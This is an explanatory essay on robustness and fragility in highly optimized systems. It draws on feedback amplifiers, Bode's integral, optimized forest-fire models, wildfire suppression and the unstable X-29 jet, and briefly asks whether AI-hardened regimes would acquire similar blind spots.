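# Robustness and fragility in highly optimized systems, from engineering and biology to regimes defended by AI

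## What it means for a system to be robust and fragile at once

In engineering and biology, a system is robust if it can keep performing a particular function when disturbed, and fragile if a small or very specific disturbance causes a large loss. Since the late 1990s, some engineers and scientists have argued that highly developed systems tend to be both at once, although everyday speech treats the two as opposites. On this view, the features that help a power grid, a computer network or a living cell withstand the disturbances it was designed or evolved to handle also leave it vulnerable to other kinds.

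The idea grew out of telephone engineering. On 2 August 1927, Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, was crossing the Hudson by ferry when he saw how to steady an unreliable amplifier by feeding part of its output back into its input. He wrote the scheme on a blank page of his morning paper, according to *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier* (Kline, 1993). His colleague Hendrik Bode worked out the mathematics of designing such circuits in a 1940 paper and a 1945 book, and a theorem on the limits of feedback is named after him. In December 1998, *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, by the physicist Carlson and the control theorist Doyle, made the general claim that systems tuned for high output under expected hazards become hypersensitive to design flaws and unexpected hazards.

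The question also applies to political regimes. AI systems that watch the population, vet the officers and help run the defences could harden a regime against revolts, coups and invasions. Would hardening it this way also create new blind spots, and if so, would they be serious enough to end the regime?

### Robust in what respect, and against what

Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, define a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a stated set of perturbations. Anyone who calls a system robust or fragile therefore has to specify the system, the property, the perturbations, and how much change still counts as staying the same. For example, a diver's watch may keep good time fifty metres underwater but not next to a strong magnet. Its timekeeping is robust to water pressure and fragile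 to magnetism, and there is no further fact about whether the watch as a whole is robust.

Here, a disturbance is any event or change, from inside or outside a system, that pushes it away from working as intended. A designed-for disturbance is one whose kind and rough frequency shaped the system's design, either through its designers or through past natural selection. An unanticipated disturbance is one that had no influence on the design.

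Several familiar virtues of systems are forms of robustness. Alderson and Doyle describe reliability as robustness to component failure, and efficiency as robustness to scarce resources. These two can conflict, because a system with only the parts it needs to run has no spares when one breaks.

A system can be robust to one disturbance and fragile to another. In a weak sense this is true of every system, since everything is fragile to something, and even a very good amplifier will break if hit with a hammer. The stronger claim, and the one worth debating, is that protecting a system against one disturbance makes it more vulnerable to another, so that it would have been less vulnerable to the second if its designers had protected it less against the first.

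### Black's amplifier

In the 1920s, AT&T carried calls across the continent through long chains of vacuum-tube amplifiers. The tubes' gain, the factor by which they multiply a signal, drifted with supply voltage, temperature and age, and the changes added up along the line. Khammash (2016), in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, quotes Black's recollection that somebody had to adjust the current in the tubes every hour, day and night, and that even then the gain varied by half a decibel to a decibel.

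*Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) describes a remedy that sounds wasteful. The designer builds an amplifier with, say, 40 decibels more gain than the job needs, a ten-thousandfold excess in energy, and then removes the excess by feeding the output back against the input.

A little algebra shows why this works. Call the amplifier's own gain A, so that an input v gives an output y = Av. Now subtract a fraction β of the output from the incoming signal u before it enters the amplifier, so that v = u − βy. Substituting gives y = A(u − βy), and for an incoming signal of size 1 this rearranges to

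y = A / (1 + Aβ).

If A is very large, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, the two A's cancel, and y is close to 1/β. The output then depends very little on the amplifier. Two resistors, R₁ and R₂, set β, which makes the output close to 1 + R₂/R₁.

Suppose R₂ is ten times R₁, which should give an overall gain of 11, and suppose A is 100,000. The formula gives 10.9988. If the amplifier then deteriorates and loses half its gain, the formula gives 10.9976, a change of about one part in nine thousand. But if R₂ is 10 per cent too large, the overall gain rises by about 9 per cent, and increasing A will not correct it.

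Khammash expresses the same contrast as relative sensitivity, which is the percentage change in the output divided by the small percentage change in a parameter that caused it. For a common modern amplifier chip, the 741, with typical values, the sensitivity is close to 0 for the amplifier's own parameters, about 0.91 for the resistor R₂, and about −0.91 for the resistor R₁.

Engineers accept this exchange because precise resistors are much easier to make than precise high-gain amplifiers. A resistor also stays nearly constant once in place, while the gain of the bare amplifier can vary by orders of magnitude. Feedback therefore shifts the output's dependence from the amplifier to the more reliable resistors. This dependence is also useful, because engineers could not set the circuit's gain if the output were insensitive to every parameter.

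When Black raised the supply voltage from 240 to 260 volts, the gain of the feedback amplifier changed by less than 0.01 decibel, compared with about 0.7 decibel for a conventional design of similar size. These changes can add up when amplifiers are connected in a chain, as in AT&T's field trial at Morristown, New Jersey, which ran seventy feedback amplifiers one after another. If all seventy drifted by these amounts in the same direction, the total error would be less than 0.7 decibel with feedback amplifiers and 49 decibels with conventional ones, a factor of roughly 80,000 in energy.

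Khammash calls the dependence on the resistors a new fragility, which seems a strong word for it. A resistor error of 1 per cent produces a gain error of slightly under 1 per cent, so a small disturbance does not cause a large loss. Black's analysis also found that feedback neither appreciably improves nor worsens stability against changes in the feedback circuit. The amplifier shows how a designer can move sensitivity from one part of a system to another, but not that moving it makes it more dangerous.

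In living cells the trade-off can be harsher. Some genes make a protein that switches off its own gene, a form of negative feedback. In Khammash's model of such a gene, the protein level without feedback has a sensitivity of 1 to the production rate and −1 to the breakdown rate, so a small change in either rate changes the protein level by the same percentage. Feedback cuts both sensitivities to about 0.22 in size. But it also introduces a sensitivity of about 2 to how steeply the protein shuts the gene down, so a small error in that steepness causes a percentage error about twice as large in the protein level. Khammash still thinks the trade-off is worthwhile, because production rates differ a lot from cell to cell, while the steepness depends on how copies of the protein join together and should vary little.

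### Why protection in one place can mean exposure in another

Protection and exposure can be connected in at least three quite different ways, and writers on the subject often run them together.

The simplest way for a system to be robust and fragile at once is through a fixed-budget tradeoff. A household with a set sum to spend on safety can buy better locks or more smoke alarms. The more it spends on locks, the less it has for alarms, so the house that is hardest to burgle may be the one where a fire goes unnoticed. But locks don't cause fires to spread, so with twice the money the household could have both.

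A conservation law constrains a designer much more tightly, because a theorem holds some total of sensitivity constant. The designer can move sensitivity about but cannot reduce it everywhere. Noise-cancelling headphones are an everyday example. A microphone inside the ear cup picks up the noise that gets through, a processor inverts the signal, and the loudspeaker plays the inverted sound to cancel the noise. This is a feedback loop like Black's. At each frequency the loop multiplies the noise by 1/(1 + L), where L is the gain once round the loop (Aβ in the amplifier). Engineers call this factor the sensitivity function. By Bode's theorem, quietening one range of frequencies makes another louder. According to *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019), the engineer Gunter Stein suggested calling this result "conservation of sensitivity dirt".

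The effect has been measured on people wearing headphones. Hilgemann, Chatzimoustafa and Jax (2024), in *Data-Driven Uncertainty Modeling for Robust Feedback Active Noise Control in Headphones*, replaced the electronics in a commercial pair of over-ear headphones with their own and tested several designs on 21 people. Their best design raised the average noise reduction at 300 hertz from about 11 decibels to about 29, but it amplified outside noise above 1,000 hertz more than the weaker design did. That is a sensible range in which to amplify noise, since the headphones' padding usually blocks high-pitched sound better than low. The design had to amplify noise at some frequencies, however much money was spent on developing it.

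The remaining connection is failure of the defence itself, in which the protective mechanism causes damage that would not otherwise have occurred. Air bags are an example. *How vehicle safety has improved over decades*, a page from the US road safety agency NHTSA, credits frontal air bags with saving more than 50,000 lives. It adds that engineers had to redesign the early ones because they could injure or kill people, especially women and children. A worse case followed with air bags made by Takata. Long exposure to heat and humidity breaks down the propellant that inflates them, which then burns too fast, and in extreme cases the inflator explodes and sprays metal at the people in the car. NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States and counts at least 400 alleged injuries, and manufacturers have recalled about 67 million of the bags. A defence that kills some people can still be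 worth having. NHTSA tells owners that a recalled air bag is much more likely to protect them than to hurt them, and that a disabled one is certain to give no protection.

Black ran into this problem as well. His amplifiers were liable to "sing", or break into oscillation on their own, when the returning signal came round with the wrong timing. This kind of singing could not have happened without the feedback path. The amplifiers were fragile, because a modest shift in timing could make an excellent one useless. Designers could not determine exactly when an amplifier would be stable until Harry Nyquist, another AT&T engineer, published a new test in 1932. Alderson and Doyle think the pattern is general and that automated control systems are the main source of fragility in complex systems, since whatever keeps a system steady in normal conditions can do extreme harm if it fails or if someone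 hijacks it.

The remedy depends on how robustness and fragility are connected. More resources ease a fixed-budget tradeoff, but under a conservation law they only help the designer choose a better place for the sensitivity. When the defence itself is the hazard, adding more of it may make things worse, and the remedy is to redesign or inspect it. If AI makes informers and soldiers cheap for a regime, any weakness caused by a shortage of them should shrink, but a weakness caused by the surveillance itself could well grow.

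Researchers disagree about how much of the fragility is unavoidable. *Complexity and robustness* (2002), a later statement of the theory of highly optimized tolerance, describes robust yet fragile behaviour and specialized internal structure as "inevitably intertwined", not accidents of evolution or engineering. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* changed one thing in Carlson and Doyle's own model, making the designer averse to large losses, and found that disasters became dramatically rarer. At least some of the fragility in that model was therefore a design choice. Proofs exist for other systems, but each covers only systems that meet its assumptions. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) derives a tradeoff between robustness and performance for networks with linear dynamics, where effects stay proportional to causes, so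 we can't assume the same tradeoff holds for an army or a secret police.

### Hazards misjudged and hazards never listed

Designers can give too little weight to a disturbance because they underestimated how often it would occur or because they never considered it.

In Carlson and Doyle's model, a forester plants an imaginary forest to survive fires, knowing from past fires how often sparks land in each spot. The forester can be wrong in two ways. One is to misjudge a frequency, as when sparks start landing often where they used to be rare. The other is to fail to consider an event at all, such as a tree taking root in a firebreak or two sparks landing at once.

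The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, an example Alderson and Doyle use, is a real case of the second sort. The rocket carried a backup flight computer to take over if the main one failed. Shortly after launch, a software fault crashed the main computer, but the same fault had already crashed the backup moments earlier. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4 and was not needed in that phase of the flight. A second computer gives good protection when computers fail independently, but none against an error they share, however accurately anyone has estimated the failure rate of a single machine.

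Some designs are robust to errors about how often each condition occurs but fragile to conditions their designers left out. Hilgemann and colleagues took 222 measurements of their over-ear headphones on 35 people, on a dummy head with the cushions propped open or strapped down tight, and on a table. They required the noise-cancelling feedback loop to stay stable for every response in the region those measurements covered, however rare. If loose fits prove more common than expected, listeners get less noise reduction, but the loop stays stable. The guarantee covers only that region, and a fit unlike any they measured could in principle fall outside it.

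Overlooking a hazard overlaps with misjudging its frequency, since leaving it out of the design has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. In practice, though, better records can correct a misjudged frequency but do little for a hazard that nobody has thought to record. For that, the designer has to rely on slack that helps against many kinds of trouble. Carlson and Doyle describe the usual engineering answer as backing off from the peak yield. A forester, for example, plants fewer trees than the known fires would allow, accepting less timber in return for some protection against a flawed firebreak or a second spark.

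## The forest fire model: planting for the fires one expects

Carlson and Doyle model a forest as a 32-by-32 grid in which each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A forester plants the trees knowing the odds of a spark in each cell, which are higher in some places than in others. A single spark then lands on the grid. It goes out if it lands on an empty cell, but if it lands on a tree, it burns that tree and every other tree it can reach by passing between neighbouring cells. The forester harvests the trees that are left.

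Carlson and Doyle score a forest by its yield, the share of all cells that still hold a tree after the fire, averaged over the places where the spark might land:

yield = density − expected burn

Yield is the density, or share of cells with trees before the spark, minus the expected burn, or average share lost to it. If the forester fills every cell, the density is 1, but any spark burns everything and the yield is 0. Leaving one column of cells empty near the middle lowers the density by only 3 per cent and splits the forest in two. If a spark is equally likely to land on any cell, the yield rises to about 0.50. Firebreaks take the place of few trees compared with the number they save, so the best forests are densely planted and divided into small patches.

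A forester who plants at random does much worse. On a very large grid, the yield of a random forest rises with density until trees fill about 59 per cent of the cells. Physicists call this the critical density because it is the point at which a connected cluster of trees first stretches across the forest. Above that density, planting more trees lowers the yield, since one spark can burn a large part of the forest.

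Carlson and Doyle tried two ways of planting by design. In one, they filled the grid except for straight firebreaks and searched for the best number and positions of the breaks. In the other, they started with an empty grid and added one tree at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield, a procedure they compare to evolution by natural selection. This procedure tests only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts, but it still gave yields above 0.9 and passed the critical density without trouble. The finished forest consisted of compact patches of trees surrounded by unbroken lines of empty cells.

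Under both methods, firebreaks are closer together where sparks are likely, because a firebreak there is useful more often. The risky areas end up with many small patches, and areas where sparks are rare end up with a few large ones. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer showed that in a large forest the best area for a patch is proportional to the local density of sparks to the power −2/3. Where sparks are eight times as dense, patches should have a quarter of the area.

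This layout makes small fires common and large fires rare, and the frequencies follow a power law. Under a power law, multiplying the size of a fire by ten divides its frequency by a fixed factor, whatever the original size. Very large fires are therefore much more frequent than they would be under a bell curve. Carlson and Doyle found power laws for several different spark patterns, including ones in which the chance of a spark falls much faster than a power law.

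### A tree in the firebreak, or sparks in a new place

An optimized forest is vulnerable to a tree taking root in one of its firebreaks. In the example with a single empty column, one tree in that column joins the two halves, and the yield falls from about 0.50 to 0.03. One stray tree usually does less damage in a forest with many patches, because it would usually connect only two of them. But the damage can still be large if one of those patches receives many sparks and the other covers a large area. Suppose a small patch covers 2 per cent of the forest and receives 30 per cent of the sparks, while the patch next to it covers 20 per cent and receives 1 per cent. Together they contribute an expected burn of 0.8 per cent of the forest. If one tree bridges the gap, that rises to 6.8 per cent. The forester left the second patch large because sparks seldom land there, but the stray tree lets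 fires spread to it from the small one.

The designed forest also does badly when the sparks fall in a different pattern. Carlson and Doyle took a forest designed for sparks that cluster in one region and exposed it to sparks that land evenly. The frequency of fires was then proportional to their size, because evenly scattered sparks hit larger patches more often. The large fires that the design had made rarest became the most common. Random forests don't have this problem, because on average they burn the same way wherever the sparks fall.

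These two weaknesses differ in how large a disturbance exposes them. A single misplaced tree is a tiny change that can cause a loss many times larger, which is fragility in the strict sense. A switch to evenly spread sparks is a much bigger change. In the spark pattern behind Carlson and Doyle's illustrations, a spark is more than 10²⁰ times as likely in the most dangerous part of the grid as in the safest corner. A forester who relied on that pattern and then met evenly spread sparks would have made an enormous forecasting error, and most designs would suffer from an error that large.

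Carlson and Doyle wrote that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". Manning, Carlson and Doyle explain in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* that it also behaves oddly on very large grids. On a grid with N cells along each side, a straight firebreak uses N of the N² cells, or 1/N of the land. When N is huge, the forester can add enough firebreaks to make every fire negligible while using almost no land. Evenly spaced firebreaks then give a nearly perfect yield wherever the sparks land.

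A forest planted for one pattern of sparks is vulnerable to a different pattern only while firebreaks are expensive, so the vulnerability is a tradeoff under a fixed budget. Firebreaks are expensive in real forests because someone has to cut them and keep them clear, so Manning and colleagues use models in which protection has an explicit price or a fixed limit.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The effect of a fixed limit is easiest to see with only two places to protect. Suppose a forester has four fire crews to divide between a stand of trees beside a road and another in a remote valley. A fire in a stand with r crews burns 1/r square kilometres before they stop it, so one crew limits it to 1 square kilometre and two crews to half that. There will be one fire, with a 0.9 chance of starting by the road and 0.1 in the valley.

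An even split puts two crews in each stand, and the fire burns 0.50 square kilometres wherever it starts. If a fire has chance p of starting in a stand, adding a little effort there reduces the expected loss by p/r² per unit of effort. With an even split, that is 0.225 by the road and 0.025 in the valley, so the forester can reduce the expected loss by moving effort from the valley to the road until p/r² is equal in both places. This happens when r is proportional to the square root of p. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1, so three crews go to the road and one to the valley. The expected loss is then 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.40 square kilometres.

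| Chance of a fire by the road | Expected loss with crews split 3 and 1 | Expected loss with crews split 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (as forecast) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 (odds reversed) | 0.93 | 0.50 |

If the odds reverse, the tuned plan loses 0.93, more than twice what the forester expected and nearly twice the loss from an even split. The two plans tie when the chance of a fire by the road is 0.75, so the forecast can be wrong by a fair amount before the tuned plan becomes the worse choice. Assigning crews by the square root of the risk helps, because the valley gets a third as many crews as the road although it has only a ninth of the risk.

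A more lopsided forecast leads to a more dangerous plan. If the forester believes the odds are 99 to 1, the best split gives the valley little more than a third of one crew's effort. The expected loss is 0.30, but it rises about ninefold, to 2.7, if the odds reverse. If the forester is certain that the valley can't catch fire, the valley gets no protection, and a fire there burns until it runs out of trees.

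More money reduces these losses but doesn't change which plan loses less when the forecast is wrong. With eight crews, the forester would send six to the road and two to the valley. The expected loss would fall to 0.20. Reversed odds would raise it to 0.47, slightly less than the loss from an even split of four crews, but an even split of eight would lose only 0.25. Extra money helps most against an unexpected fire if some of it goes to places where fire is forecast to be unlikely. The same arithmetic would apply to a ruler dividing a security budget between two threats.

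Manning and colleagues give a general formula for any number of categories of fire. For fires that spread over a surface, where the loss falls with the square of the effort, the best effort for each category is proportional to the cube root of its probability instead of the square root. Common fires still get the most protection, so they stay small.

### Giving up a little yield to avoid disasters

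The designers in these examples care only about the average loss, so they accept a small chance of losing most of the forest as readily as a larger chance of losing a small part of it, if the average is the same. Newman, Girvan and Farmer objected that a sensible forester wouldn't do this, even if the forecast were perfect and the firebreaks had no flaws. They compared such a designer to a gambler who always bets to maximize the average return and is therefore certain to go broke eventually.

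In their alternative, the forester values a fire that burns a share s of the forest at

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α.

When α is 1, this is the original model. Lower values of α give large losses extra weight, and when α is below 0, losing the entire forest counts as infinitely bad. They called the result "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD, a joke on the acronym HOT.

On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the original design had an average yield of 0.904. Setting α to −3 lowered it to 0.900, and setting α to −5 lowered it to 0.888. In return, large fires became much rarer and the chance of losing everything disappeared. With α at −5, fire frequencies followed the original power law over only about the smallest fifth of the range of fire sizes. Giving up so little yield for this protection seems a very good trade, although *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* warns that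 the loss from caution could be larger in other models, or where firebreaks are expensive.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer also conjectured, but did not test, that a cautious design would cope better with gaps in the firebreaks and changes in where sparks land. They reasoned that its largest patches are smaller, so a gap joining two of them would create a smaller combined patch, and sparks in unexpected places would have less to burn.

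In the example with two stands, a dislike of disasters can protect against a bad forecast even when the designer fully trusts the forecast. Suppose the forester minimizes the average of the squared loss, which gives extra weight to a bad fire, and can divide a crew's time between the stands. The best plan is then about 2.7 crews by the road and 1.3 in the valley. Compared with the original plan, the expected loss rises only from 0.40 to 0.41, while the loss under reversed odds falls from 0.93 to 0.73. The rare fire does the most damage under the original plan, so a cautious designer devotes more crew time to it. This example is, however, much simpler than a real forest.

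Dividing the forest among several owners can have a similar effect. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) treated the forest as a game between players who each plan for themselves. As the number of players grew, the landscape became more uniform and its protection matched the pattern of lightning less closely, which made it more resilient when the lightning changed. With an intermediate number of players, the forest was robust to the lightning they expected and not very fragile to other patterns. Some of the fragility in Carlson and Doyle's forest therefore comes from a single planner tuning every part of it to the same forecast.

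### Do real fires follow the predicted curve?

Carlson and Doyle presented highly optimized tolerance (HOT) as a rival to self-organized criticality, another explanation of power laws, which the physicists Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld proposed in 1987. Self-organized criticality is the idea that some systems drift to a critical point without anyone tuning them. The standard example is a sandpile that steepens as grains drop one at a time, until a single grain can set off a slide of any size. In the forest version, trees sprout at random and lightning occasionally burns a cluster of them.

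*Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) contrasts how the two theories explain disasters. A large event in a self-organized system is a random fluctuation that happened to grow, whereas in an optimized system it results from a design that allows rare disturbances to do great damage in order to limit the damage from common ones.

Researchers have tried to choose between the theories using the sizes of real fires. For each size, they count the fires at least that large and plot the count against the size on logarithmic scales. A power law appears as a straight line, and its slope shows how quickly large fires become rare. The table gives the slopes at issue.

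| Source of the slope | Slope | How much rarer fires become when the size threshold rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organized forest fire model | −0.15 | about 2 times |
| Real fires, roughly | −1/2 | 10 times |
| Carlson and Doyle's simulations | about −1 | 100 times |
| Exact solution by Newman, Girvan and Farmer | −3/2 | 1,000 times |

By these figures, the self-organized model produces too many large fires and the optimized forest far too few. Newman, Girvan and Farmer noted that their slope of −3/2 did not match the measured −1/2, and they could not explain why Carlson and Doyle's simulations had given a third slope.

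Manning and colleagues replied that −3/2 applies only where firebreaks are dense and patches small. The fixed-budget version of the model, which the two-stand example simplifies, gives −1/2 for fires spreading over a surface. To show that the two results are compatible, they analysed a one-dimensional forest with a limited number of firebreaks. The slope changed from −2 for the smallest fires to −1 for the largest, matching the values that the two versions of the theory give in one dimension.

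The reply assumes that the records contain fires of many closely spaced sizes. Manning and colleagues found that a single optimized forest doesn't always produce the slope that the simple calculation gives. In one of their examples, the calculation gave −1, but the actual slope was −2. The gentler slope appears when the fire sizes are closely spaced, and Manning and colleagues suggest that this is true of most records because they combine data from many systems, or from one system over a long time. That is plausible for fires across a whole country, but needing the assumption makes the match with −1/2 less impressive.

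In *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (2005), Moritz, Morais and colleagues, including Carlson and Doyle, tested the version with slope −1/2 against real records. These included 4,284 fires on land run by the US Fish and Wildlife Service, 298 fires in the Australian Capital Territory, and large fires in the western United States dated from tree rings as far back as 1150. They fixed the slope in advance and adjusted only the overall scale and the sizes at which the curve bends at its two ends. The curve fitted all the records closely.

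They also studied Los Padres National Forest, 8,700 square kilometres of mostly shrubland on the central Californian coast. Over 85 years it had about 800 recorded fires. Half of these burned less than 0.8 square kilometres each, but the largest burned 890. The 15 largest fires, about 2 per cent of the total, accounted for half of all the land burned. A manager who judged the danger by the typical fire would badly underestimate it.

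No forester laid out this shrubland, but Moritz and colleagues suggest that it was optimized as plants and fire adjusted to each other over thousands of years, until the vegetation suited the local pattern of burning. To explore this, they ran a detailed simulation called HFire, using the terrain, plants and weather of the nearby Santa Monica Mountains. The simulated fire sizes matched the Los Padres record almost perfectly, except for the two largest fires.

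HFire does not optimize anything, and its fires start evenly across the land. In Carlson and Doyle's grid, evenly distributed sparks would lead to equal patches and fires of equal size, so the variety of fire sizes in HFire must have another source. Weather is a likely one, since the largest fires coincided at least partly with the hot, dry Santa Ana winds. Moritz and colleagues argue that the vegetation maps they fed into the simulation already reflect a long adjustment to fire, which may be true. But if a simulation that optimizes nothing can reproduce the curve, the curve alone can't show that optimization produced it, and Moritz and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not prove that HOT is the mechanism.

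Fire sizes may not even follow a power law. Marković and Gros note that over a limited range of sizes, a power law can be hard to tell from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. They show data on wildfires on US federal land from 1986 to 1996 that don't follow a power law across the whole range. *Forest-Fire Model with Resistant Trees* (2011) cites work by Corral and co-authors in which a lognormal distribution fitted forest fire sizes and a power law did not. Moritz and colleagues use a curve that bends at both ends, so a departure from a straight line doesn't refute it, but makes the exact slope less informative.

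This dispute matters less to the question of fragility than the attention it has received suggests. Carlson and Doyle themselves called power laws "the least consequential" of the features they listed. A record of fire sizes can't show what would happen if the sparks moved or a firebreak failed. Finding that out requires changing the system and observing the result.

Moritz and colleagues came closest when they added a non-native annual grass to HFire as the main fuel for the first few years after each fire. The grass burned so easily that most sparks led to spreading fires. Each fire left more ground for the grass, and eventually most fires covered almost the entire landscape. Before the grass was added, the shrubland had coped with eight ignitions a year and regular spells of extreme wind. This change fits the theory, but they didn't compare the shrubland with vegetation less well adjusted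 to the old pattern of fire, so the result doesn't show that the adjustment made the shrubland more vulnerable to the grass.

### Putting out the small fires

People who manage real forests cut firebreaks, but in much of the world they also try to put out every fire, and they succeed with nearly all the small ones. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this success can lead to worse fires.

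The better-known failure is the suppression paradox. Putting out a fire leaves dead wood and undergrowth that would otherwise have burned, which makes a later fire more intense and harder to stop. This is a failure of the defence itself, because the firefighting left the extra fuel.

Kreider and colleagues call the other effect the suppression bias. Crews can put out mild fires far more easily than intense ones, so the fires that escape are mostly those that burn in extreme weather. This bias appears immediately, even if no fuel has built up.

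Almost no landscape is free of firefighting, so historical data can't easily separate the two effects. Kreider and colleagues instead simulated millions of fires under five policies, ranging from no firefighting to the most that crews could realistically achieve. They kept each fire's weather, fuel and terrain the same across policies and measured severity, the damage to plants and soil, on a scale from 0 to 3. Maximum firefighting raised average severity by 0.21 points, as much as 102 years of climate change would have without any firefighting. The share of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled, on average.

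The burning also became far more concentrated. The largest 1 per cent of fires accounted for 4 per cent of the burned area with no firefighting and 91 per cent with maximum firefighting. The real figure for the United States is about 98 per cent.

Crews in the simulation could only make a fire smaller, and firefighting reduced the total burned area. Average severity rose because the mild fires dropped out of the average, just as the average hospital patient would be sicker if family doctors treated all the minor cases. The bias alone does not make any particular fire worse, but it means that people and wildlife rarely experience mild fires and that the forest loses the benefits of those fires, such as clearing away fuel.

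Firefighting reduces the burned area at first but also makes it grow faster as conditions get worse. In a simulation of a drying climate, the area burned grew by 5.0 per cent a year under maximum firefighting, doubling every 14 years, compared with 1.8 per cent a year without firefighting, doubling every 39 years. A society that relies on its fire crews therefore sees small losses for a long time and then a steep rise, because each dry year produces more fires that the crews can't stop.

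The paradox would add to this, but Kreider and colleagues left it out by treating each fire as independent of earlier ones, so they consider their overall estimate of the harm conservative. They did test higher levels of fuel, and found that a century of accumulated fuel raised severity by about as much as maximum firefighting did. *Fire spread simulations using Cell2Fire on synthetic and real landscapes*, published in July 2025, listed fuel from decades of fire exclusion among the reasons that communities face a greater risk of catastrophic fires.

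Not every simulation finds that firefighting concentrates the damage. In an earlier study of Mediterranean landscapes, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, strong active firefighting cut the burned area by up to about 89 per cent and also reduced the share of it that burned in large fires. The result probably depends largely on what crews can do in extreme weather. Kreider and colleagues assumed that crews can do almost nothing against the most intense fires. If crews can stop some of those too, the large fires shrink along with the small ones.

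Kreider and colleagues also tested a policy of letting mild fires burn and concentrating on the more intense ones that crews can still control. The share of each fire that burned at high severity was about 17 per cent lower than with no firefighting, and the burned area doubled only every 44 years as the climate dried. Managers would find this policy hard to carry out, because it means more frequent light smoke and the public would have to accept that crews will leave some fires alone. It also becomes harder to apply as the climate dries and people build more houses in places that burn, because fewer fires are then mild enough to leave.

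## Unstable aircraft: what feedback control can and cannot remove

Cheaper firebreaks ease the tradeoff between expected and unexpected fires in Carlson and Doyle's forest. Engineers who use feedback to stabilize an unstable aircraft face a firmer limit, because Bode's theorem fixes the loop's total sensitivity however much they spend. The X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992, came close to that limit. In a 1989 lecture called *Respect the Unstable*, later printed as Stein (2003), Stein used the aircraft to explain what the theorem means in practice. Stein worked at Honeywell, which supplied the X-29's control hardware and software.

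An aircraft is stable in pitch when its lift acts behind its centre of gravity. If a gust raises the nose, the added lift raises the rear of the aircraft and brings the nose back down. On the X-29 the lift acted ahead of the centre of gravity, so when the nose rose, the added lift made it rise faster.

The designers chose this layout because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to keep it level, which adds weight and cancels some of the lift. They wanted only a slight instability at supersonic speeds, but below the speed of sound the lift acts much further forward, which made the X-29 far more unstable.

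Engineers measure this kind of instability by an unstable pole, a number p such that a small uncorrected deviation grows by a factor of e^(pt) in t seconds. The X-29's pole was as high as 6 per second, at which an error in pitch doubles about every 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long. In *Sweeping forward* (Johnsen, 2013), the test pilot Rogers Smith recalls letters from technical experts who warned against flying the aircraft at all because it was too unstable.

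### Bode's integral

The X-29's sensors measured the motion of its nose, its computers compared this with the pilot's command, and hydraulic actuators moved the control surfaces to correct the difference. The loop's sensitivity function has the same form as that of noise-cancelling headphones,

S = 1 / (1 + L),

where L is now the gain through the computers, actuators, aircraft and sensors. If the size of S, written |S|, is 0.1 at some frequency, the loop cuts disturbances there to a tenth. If it is 2, the loop doubles them.

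L describes the timing of the returning signal as well as its strength. When L equals −1, the signal comes back at full strength, timed to reinforce the disturbance. S is then infinite, and the loop oscillates on its own, as Black's amplifiers did when they sang. A high peak in |S| means L comes close to −1 at some frequency. The loop amplifies disturbances near that frequency, and a small error in the engineers' model of the aircraft could make the loop unstable.

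Bode's integral adds up the logarithm of |S| over all frequencies, from zero to infinity. Engineers call whatever the loop controls the plant. If the plant is stable without any help,

∫ ln|S| dω = 0.

ω is the frequency in radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.3 radians per second). The logarithm is negative where the loop shrinks disturbances and positive where it magnifies them, so the two areas cancel exactly. Suppose a loop cuts disturbances tenfold over a band 1 radian per second wide, which gives an area of −2.3. If the matching amplification is spread evenly over a band ten times as wide, disturbances there grow by 26 per cent. If that band is only twice as wide, they more than triple.

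In the 1980s the engineer Jim Freudenberg extended the result to plants that are unstable without control. The total is then positive:

∫ ln|S| dω = π × (the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles).

If the deviation oscillates as it grows, the pole is a complex number whose real part gives the growth rate. The X-29 had one unstable pole in pitch, so the total was 6π, or about 18.8. Its loop had to amplify more than it suppressed, whichever controller the designers chose.

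The theorem applies only if the loop is linear, its behaviour does not change over time, and it is causal, meaning that it responds only to what has already happened. The feedback must also stabilize the whole system, and L must fall faster than in inverse proportion to frequency at high frequencies. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* gives an example that breaks the last condition, L = (s + 1)/s², where s is the complex frequency. The total is then −π/2, so the loop suppresses more than it amplifies. Physical loops meet this condition because the controller and the aircraft both stop responding to very fast signals, and together they make L fall quickly enough.

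### How much room there is for the amplification

Stein describes the theorem as conservation of dirt. The control designer digs ditches and must pile the dirt from each one somewhere else. If the plant is unstable, the site already has a pile of dirt on it.

Real hardware prevents a designer from spreading the amplification so thinly over an enormous range of frequencies that it no longer matters. Stein points out that the loop would have to respond very precisely over that whole range, which it can't do because metal flexes, actuators lag, and computers take samples only so often. He calls the range over which the loop behaves as designed the available bandwidth. Above it, engineers can ensure only that the loop's gain dies away, so nearly all the amplification has to fit below it. A stricter form of the integral, which applies to self-fuelling reactions among other things, would rule out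 spreading the amplification this thinly even with perfect hardware.

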